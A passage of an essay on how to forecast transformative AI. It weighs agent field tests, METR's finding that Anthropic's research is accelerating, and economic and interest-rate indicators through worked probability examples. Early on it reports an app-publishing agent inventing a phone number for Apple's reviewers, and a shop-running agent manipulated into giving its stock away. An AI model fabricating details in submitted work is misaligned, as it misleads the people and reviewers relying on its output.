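In spring 2026 they started a project called CRUX to run these tests regularly. Kapoor and colleagues' essay of the same title describes its team as 17 researchers, including Narayanan, with a range of expectations about AI. Their first experiment asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They kept the app simple because they were less interested in the programming than in the other steps needed to publish it. The agent had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, complete Apple's forms and pass Apple's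 review.

The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent made two errors. It forgot where it had stored some login details, and a person had to intervene. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. An employer would care about the invented number, but a benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed it.

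Other open-world tests have had uneven results. In February 2026 Claude built a working C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, for about $20,000. An agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic did less well. Anthropic reported weekly profits in a later phase, but *Wall Street Journal* journalists still talked the agent into giving everything away. Kapoor and colleagues find that agents remain brittle when they use a computer by looking at the screen. The tasks they can manage that way are between a tenth and a hundredth as long as those they can manage in text. So far, AI seems to excel at work that can be checked rather than at everything.

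One success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds on only one attempt in twenty could also produce it, and people are more likely to write up the attempts that worked. Repeating the test helps, since twenty successes in a row are about 6.7 times as likely from an agent that is 99 percent reliable as from one that is 90 percent reliable. But at the cost of the first experiment, twenty attempts would take $20,000. The conditions also change, since an agent tested next year may find this year's solution on the internet.

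The CRUX team plans to run a new experiment every month or two, according to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026). The results would be more useful to forecasters if the team named each task in advance, had optimists and sceptics write down its chance of success, and published the failures too.

### Which tests would be decisive?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" for AI. As Kanchwala (2026) describes it in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the test is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version from February that uses knowledge up to 1901 and asks for Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Hassabis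 regards high scores on fixed benchmarks as little more than optimisation for narrow tasks.

The 1911 test has an unusual advantage because somebody has clearly predicted that AI will fail it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with the assumptions. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks coming up with them requires a model of the physical world that AI can use to imagine experiments. He already expected AI to become good at formal proof, so the Riemann result gives him little reason to change his mind, but he would have reason to if AI passed the 1911 test.

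It would be hard to run a fair test of whether an AI trained only on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity. A single later textbook in the training data could reveal the theory. The AI would also already have one of Einstein's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, because he had published it by 1907. If examiners read a thousand attempts and pick out the one that resembles general relativity, they have done part of the work, so the AI should have to choose its own best theory and defend it. Failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model.

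Ordinary errands are at the other extreme. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The difficulty is reliability. An assistant that gets 95 percent of errands right has only a 36 percent chance of completing twenty without a mistake, while one that gets 99 percent right has an 82 percent chance. The main ways to pass this test without a reliable assistant are to redesign websites for AI agents and to have staff quietly fix mistakes. Unlike the 1911 test, errands resemble work that people pay for. But this evidence would probably come late, because firms would start selling the service as soon as it worked.

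Some tests depend on human taste. *hurtling through 2026* grades predictions, including one about AI making a game from a one-paragraph prompt. The game must have at least ten hours of play that the forecaster considers as good as a named favourite. Two AI models asked to judge agreed that no AI had done this by mid-2026. Companies would find such a test hard to train for, but another judge might disagree about the result.

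The next table compares five tests, using invented probabilities that AI will pass each one by the end of 2028. The sceptic here thinks AI will remain much better at checkable work than at other work.

| Test | Optimist | Sceptic | A pass favours the optimist by | A failure favours the sceptic by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect score on a new benchmark | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Another Millennium Prize problem | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
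| General relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Errands with 99 percent reliability | 70% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Ten messy projects of several weeks each, chosen by sceptics | 65% | 20% | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The benchmark has the highest ratio for a failure, but neither side expects one. A pass on the 1911 test would be strong evidence, but a failure wouldn't. On these numbers, the messy projects are the best choice because either result would be useful evidence. They could also give an early warning, since evaluators can pay for attempts that are still too expensive for ordinary use. If the onlooker now at 44 percent shares this sceptic's doubts, rather than those of someone who expects slow adoption, a pass would raise her probability to 72 percent and a failure would lower it to 26 percent.

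## What does it show if AI speeds up AI research?

AI companies improve their models by spending money on computing power and researchers, and past trends partly reflect how fast that spending has grown. If AI does some of the researchers' work, a company gets more research without hiring anyone, and the resulting better models can then do more of the work. This is the main way AI could improve much faster than past trends suggest, so both sides watch for it. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on it, and Narayanan has said it could cause a break with normal technology. It should show up inside AI companies well before it affects the rest of the economy.

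A forecast that extrapolates the past year's progress already includes the help AI gave researchers during that year. The forecast date gets closer only if that help grows, because the same amount of help would just continue the trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on what the companies said about themselves. On 5 November, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon graph, published its findings from an assessment for which Anthropic let it examine internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the company's unreleased models.

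Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The main publishable evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

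When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes them less useful for this purpose, and Kinniment and colleagues warned two weeks later that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

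METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times. This guess is much less certain than the index, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

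Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

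### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already defined "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, which sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or the company must expect it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees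 that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold.

It is good that Anthropic defined the sign in advance. But an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, so a forecaster has no reason to treat them differently. The choice of baseline has a larger effect. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, the same recent progress would give a smaller ratio against a more typical baseline.

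### Could something else have caused it?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, has a simpler explanation for the acceleration. The best scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. They did so about a year later, by a similar amount. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were still too weak to help much. So perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later.

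This fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because a trend that includes OpenAI was already steeper before October 2025. It also fits METR's view that something other than AI had a large effect at first. The disagreement is about what has kept Anthropic's progress fast since then, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is the cause.

The staff interviews also point to other causes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". And when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in the spring, it said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). If that was true and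 METR is right about October, AI's contribution must have grown very quickly in about half a year.

The data also allow for a one-off jump. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend, the new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models' scores alone could support a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

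A trend for the whole industry can steepen even if no company speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this in revenue. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This effect can't explain METR's main result, which compares Anthropic with itself, but it is a reason not to treat faster progress at the frontier as separate confirmation.

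More data should help decide between these explanations. A late benefit from reinforcement learning would raise the pace once, whereas growing help from AI should raise it again. Another test uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both started to publish it. If this loss falls unusually fast in the models of 2027, reinforcement learning can't be the reason.

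### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a far larger change in how much work researchers get done, though the doubling itself may sound small when AI writes most of a company's code.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. For the total to rise from one unit to two while compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms must contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range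 of 2 to 3 times.

Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests the lower end. If they contributed nine-tenths of that growth, the factor is 2.1. This step also assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If benchmark scores have risen for some other reason, such as closer tuning to the tests, algorithms may have improved less than the calculation implies.

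Next, Cotra allows for the fact that researchers also need computing power for experiments. She uses a standard economic formula (a Cobb-Douglas function) and gives the two inputs equal weight:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of AI research takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. "Labour" here means the combined work of people and AI, measured in the output of unaided researchers.

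The equal weights are a guess, so the table shows how much labour the formula requires with other weights and with smaller speed-ups from AI. The table assumes that algorithms used to contribute half of all progress. The 1.3 in the last row is 80 percent of the acceleration METR found with all developers included.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour, if its weight is 2/3 | If its weight is 1/2 | If its weight is 1/3 |
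|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 times | 6 times | 14 times |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times |

If extra labour were useless without extra compute for experiments, no amount of labour alone could explain the acceleration.

Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so faster progress uses them up sooner. If algorithms have improved at 2.5 times the old pace for eight months, researchers have made twenty months' worth of improvements, a year's worth more than usual. If finding the next ones then takes 50% more labour, the labour required rises from 6.25 times to 9.4 times. The 50% is an invented figure, and without this effect the estimate stays near 6.

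Cotra notes that 10 is close to the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji on Slack. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The match also isn't very impressive, because reasonable assumptions give estimates anywhere from 2 to 27.

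Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, a factor of just over 2 would fit the bottom row of the table better than the top one.

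Cotra's derivation is useful for working out what must be true inside Anthropic if METR is right, but it can't show that METR is right, because it assumes the AI-driven doubling. If Anthropic was merely late to benefit from reinforcement learning, its researchers may not have become even twice as productive, let alone ten times.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

A tenfold increase in labour is hard to reconcile with what AI can do on its own. If AI did part of a researcher's work instantly and didn't help with the rest, it would have to do 90 percent of the work to make the researcher ten times as productive.

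If AI did half of all research work, the rest would take half the time, so labour would be twice as productive. Under Cotra's equal weights, and if algorithms contribute half of all progress, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

This calculation leaves out some of AI's help. An unfinished attempt can still save time, and AI lets people do work they would otherwise have skipped. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to drop ideas that would take a day or two to try, and now test far more of them. Still, a forecaster who accepts the tenfold figure should be able to explain where the other gains come from.

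Direct tests also suggest that AI can't yet replace researchers. Hong tested models on eleven tasks from Epoch AI's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the verdict on whether AI could automate the organisation was "not yet". METR's staff were also unimpressed by the evaluations that models designed for them.

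These failures don't contradict METR. A company can double its pace by having people choose the experiments while AI runs them, and METR agrees that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But the failures are evidence against the forecast that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027, because that would require AI to get much better at having ideas and judging results within about a year. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they already saw "signs of life" in autonomous work, which is some evidence for the forecast.

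### Is Google speeding up too?

If AI was doubling the pace at one leading company, the others should have noticed something similar. A *Financial Times* interview with Google DeepMind's new chief gives a hint that Google has. موريس (2026) recounts the interview in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"). This is not a measurement, though, and the chief had a reason to sound confident, since he also called leadership in AI the company's "top priority".

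Google's position on the Epoch index is more informative. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 but behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google had not been this close to the frontier since February. If Anthropic alone had sped up, Google should have fallen further behind it. AI may therefore be speeding up Google's research as well, but one model is weak evidence, and extra compute can also narrow a gap for a while.

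### Does the acceleration feed on itself?

Suppose AI is ten years of progress, at the old pace, from reaching some level. If the pace doubles and then stays constant, getting there takes five years. If the pace doubles again with every five years' worth of progress, it takes 2.7 years, and if it doubles with every two years' worth, it takes 1.4. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on this kind of compounding.

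Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. He has learned less about the other two links. The company has progressed about twice as fast without faster growth in compute, which he takes as evidence against economists who think compute limits everything. But the limit might still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs.

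His conclusion about the economists holds only if AI's labour caused the doubling. He acknowledges this and says that anyone who doubts that AI was the cause should instead conclude that progress was easier than they had thought.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cost might become one. OpenAI's heaviest users were spending $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay observes that even a company paying a tenth of list price can afford only a few more doublings like that.

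### Who changed their forecast, and should they have?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In August Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all moved that even-odds date to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

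METR's result was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. When they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these also used data from Anthropic, so they are not independent of METR's report.

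Other forecasters reacted differently. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Mowshowitz hardly changed his view, because the companies had been saying much the same for months and he had believed them.

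How much someone should change their mind depends on how much they trust METR's judgement. There are good reasons to trust it. METR saw the redacted evidence, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and it was about to sell shares to the public. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

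Suppose METR had a 70 percent chance of reaching this conclusion if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more, and a 10 percent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 7. Someone who had given such a speed-up a 4 percent chance should now give it only 23 percent. Someone who had started at 15 percent, perhaps because they did not fully trust the model, should now be at 55 percent.

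Suppose the AI researcher has a 75 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if METR is right, and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. The person who gives METR a 23 percent chance of being right should then put the overall chance of arrival in 2027 at 33 percent, and the person who gives it 55 percent should put it at about 50. These inputs are invented, but they show that keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate is risky because it treats the estimate as certain. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3.

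A large move towards earlier dates therefore seems justified, even though most of the evidence is secret. But a forecaster would probably need strong reasons apart from METR's report to be confident that the AI researcher will arrive in 2027. The index, the redacted data, the staff polls and Anthropic's statement to investors all describe the same company, and METR had already taken most of them into account, so it would be a mistake to count them again. Governments might reasonably want more than METR's word before they restrict anyone, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

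The probability for 2041 should change less than the probability for 2027. The onlooker at 44 percent had nearly all her remaining probability on the view that AI will improve quickly on tests without transforming the world by 2041. That view also predicts fast progress on well-specified tasks, the only kind METR measured. She might think METR's finding had a 20 percent chance if AI will transform the world by 2041, 15 percent if it will improve only on tests, and 2 percent if progress is slow. In that case she should move to 52 percent. If METR had found the same acceleration on messy work, it might be reasonable to think that finding three times as likely if AI will transform the world by 2041 as if it will improve only on tests, and she would be at 71 percent.

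## When would the economy show it?

Faster research inside an AI company doesn't persuade many economists, because a company can double its pace on its own tests without anyone outside getting more done. They would rather see AI's effects in the figures for output, jobs and wages. Those figures cover the messy work that benchmarks leave out, and firms that keep paying for AI presumably benefit from it. AI is also transformative because of its economic effects, so looking for them in the figures tests for the transformation directly.

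### What would count?

The US economy has long grown by 2 to 3 percent a year. Forecasters have proposed several higher growth rates as signs of transformation, and these are easiest to compare by how quickly the economy would double at each rate.

| Growth per year | Economy doubles in | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | The low end of normal US growth |
| 5% | 14 years | Faster than the late-1990s boom, which reached about 4% |
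| 7% | 10 years | The top of the economists' 80 percent interval for 2050, if AI advances rapidly |
| 10% | 7 years | China during its decades of catching up |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth |

In a 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin uses 30 percent economic growth as a rough benchmark for transformative AI because it is about ten times the present rate. He says that even 5 percent growth "would be astounding".

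Annual economic growth of 30 percent may suit a definition, but it is too high for an indicator, because growth that fast would be obvious without statistics. Growth never came close to that rate during the industrial revolution. An ordinary boom could produce 5 percent growth for one year, so five years at that rate would be much stronger evidence. Ten percent growth for several years in a rich country, outside a recovery from a slump, would have no ordinary explanation.

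Jobs and incomes could change before growth does. If employment fell in many unrelated occupations while output kept rising, a recession couldn't be the reason. The labour share, the part of output paid to workers, should also fall if firms replace staff with AI and their owners keep the savings.

### Could growth become explosive?

At present, people are the one input that a growing economy can't order more of. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than double the output. If AI could do everything a worker does, the economy could manufacture workers and use their earnings to make more. Suppose a set of AI workers, with the chips, power and robots they need, earned enough in three years to pay for a second set. If the owners reinvested everything, that part of the economy would grow by 26 percent a year. It would grow faster if some AI workers designed better chips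 and algorithms.

The usual reply is that output depends on the tasks AI can't do. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does some of them at no cost, and everyone it replaces moves to the others. If AI does 80 percent of the work, five times as many people are available for the remaining 20 percent, so output can rise at most fivefold.

| Share of work AI does | Output can rise | Extra growth per year if this takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
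|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% | 6% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 11% |

Bottlenecks limit how far output rises, but growth could still be very fast until output reaches that limit. AI that took over 80 percent of all work within ten years would be transformative even if people did the rest forever. A sceptic therefore needs to argue that AI will take over a much smaller share of work, or will take much longer to do so.

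The table leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. People would buy more of whatever became cheap, which would increase AI's effect on the economy, but a redundant accountant can't become a nurse overnight, which would reduce it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews the main growth models, finds their predictions extremely sensitive to assumptions like these. Even the direction of wages is unclear, because wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI in different scenarios by Korinek and Suh. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that AGI is far away.

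### From invention to output

Even AI that could do every job would have to spread through the economy before it changed GDP. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on this process, and electricity is the standard example.

1. **Invention.** Engineers had practical electric generators and motors by about 1880. The equivalent for AI is the large language model.
2. **Products.** Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and customers could buy electricity instead of generating it. AI companies now sell chatbots and agents.
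3. **Early use.** Factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that drove the machines. They gained little. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to write the same memos a bit faster is at this stage.
4. **Reorganisation.** Later owners gave each machine its own motor, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Most of the gain came from this.

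In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced the delay between the arrival of electric power and its effect on factory productivity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

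Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. If a firm with 100 workers takes five off production to redesign how it works, its measured output falls, because statisticians don't count the new design as a product. The gains appear years later. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

Most AI use still seems to be at the third stage. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, says AI is in the first five years of a fifty-year process. During a few weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for searching and for creative jobs such as the seating chart. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) calls adoption so far normal and even boring. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, others try it, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to learn.

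Those observations fit slow diffusion, but also the early years of fast diffusion. Optimists point out that strong AGI could do some of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory.

### Why the figures may move too late

If AI spreads slowly, economic figures won't show its effects until long after the capability exists. Suppose someone builds strong AGI in 2033, and it takes half as long as electricity did to raise productivity, or about twenty years. Productivity would surge in about 2053, and GDP would look normal until then.

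If AI speeds up AI research first, economic growth may not visibly change until shortly before AI becomes transformative. Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth, and this contribution doubles every year. After three years it is 0.8 points, which is hard to tell from normal variation. After four years it is 1.6 points and probably visible, and after seven it is 12.8. Economists would have about three years between noticing the effect and seeing growth faster than China's was during its boom. If the contribution doubled every six months instead, they would have eighteen months, and would spend some of that time waiting for reliable data. For example, the first estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, but *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports a revised figure of 4.3 percent.

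Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence against transformative AI within fifteen years. Years without transformative AI favour the sceptic only slightly, and years of ordinary growth favour him even less, because the AI may have arrived but not yet spread through the economy. If US growth stays below 5 percent through the end of 2029, the likelihood ratio favouring a sceptic who gives a 5 percent probability over the constant-hazard forecaster who gives 50 percent is at most 1.14.

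The same three years would be strong evidence against a faster forecast. Someone who had given growth above 5 percent an 80 percent chance by then would have given growth of 5 percent or less, the actual outcome, only a 20 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio against their forecast would be about 5.

### The readings in late 2026

AI companies' revenue should rise before GDP does, because customers pay as soon as they find a use. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed an annual revenue rate of $100 billion. That is about 0.3 percent of US GDP, although many of their customers are abroad. To reach a tenth of US GDP, or about $3 trillion, their revenue would have to grow more than thirtyfold, which would take a little over three years if it tripled every year. A sceptic can easily accept revenue of a few hundred billion dollars, which would make AI a very large software business,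 but $3 trillion would be much harder to reconcile with slow adoption.

Spending on AI is a less useful sign of transformative AI than spending by its users, because building data centres can raise growth for a year or two even if nobody finds much use for them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double. That increase would equal about 1.2 percent of US GDP, although part of it goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. The investment is still evidence of what the firms expect. Wachter and Wachter argue that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) adds that this may require productivity to nearly triple.

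US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, though, and over the whole year productivity grew by 2.4 percent, barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but that cycle was unusually weak and much of the improvement came before AI was in wide use.

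The labour share fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Optimists would expect a fall, but the share was declining well before language models existed, so one more low reading doesn't favour their view over the sceptics'. A drop of several points in a few years would be evidence for the optimists.

Employers are hiring slowly but not cutting jobs on a large scale. The US economy added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while hours worked stayed the same. Mutikani suggests that higher productivity could explain the weak hiring. The economy then lost jobs in November, but economists mostly dismissed the loss as a blip.

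The 2026 studies of young workers had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was responsible for the fall in hiring of young people in Canada, since their hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

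A gap confined to beginners fits both views. Sceptics can say that firms cut junior hiring first when money is tight, or that AI replaces only a narrow range of simple tasks, while optimists can say that those tasks are just the first that AI will replace. The views differ on whether the gap will spread to experienced workers and more occupations.

The following table gives rough judgements of how each indicator might look in 2030.

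| Indicator | Late 2026 | 2030, if AI spreads like earlier technologies | 2030, if transformation is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Over $100 billion | A few hundred billion, with slowing growth | Over $1 trillion and still doubling |
| Growth in US output per hour | 2.4% over the year | 1.5 to 3% | Above 4% for several years |
| US labour share | 52.7% | About a point lower | Several points lower |
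| Employment | Some studies find a gap for young workers in exposed jobs | The gap stays where it is or closes | Employment falls among experienced workers in many occupations |

An optimist who expects transformative AI in the late 2030s should also expect something like the middle column in 2030, perhaps with higher revenue. The onlooker at 52 percent might think that today's ordinary figures were 90 percent likely if AI is going to transform the world by 2041, and 94 percent likely if it is going to improve only on tests. The figures would then lower her probability of transformation by 2041 to 51 percent.

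### What do interest rates imply?

Economic statistics describe the past, but bond prices contain a forecast. A real interest rate is what a lender earns above inflation. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives, if investors expect it. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save now. So do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In either case fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to pay more. The standard formula is

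*r* = *ρ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), and *σ* is how much they care about keeping their consumption steady. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives 31.

Since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, Chow and colleagues used a version of the formula that averages over possible arrival years. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it causes extinction, and 30 percent growth otherwise. The table shows how much various forecasts made at the start of 2023 should have raised the 30-year real rate.

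| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate was 1.6 percent, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were firmly rejecting the shortest timelines. Sceptics took up the argument, including in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which used interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors saw little chance of AGI.

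The 30-year real rate has since risen by 1.4 points, to around 3 percent by August 2026, near an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). If the whole rise came from expectations of transformative AI, and investors had given it no chance in 2022, the same model implies a hazard of about 1.5 percent a year, or a 20 percent chance within fifteen years. The 50 percent chance in the running example would need a rise of about 4.3 points.

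The 10-year real rate has since risen further, from an average of 2.40 percent in August (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) to 2.92 percent on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). If the 30-year rate rose by the same amount, the implied chance is about 26 percent. This rise is at least slight evidence against the view of sceptics who cited low rates in 2023.

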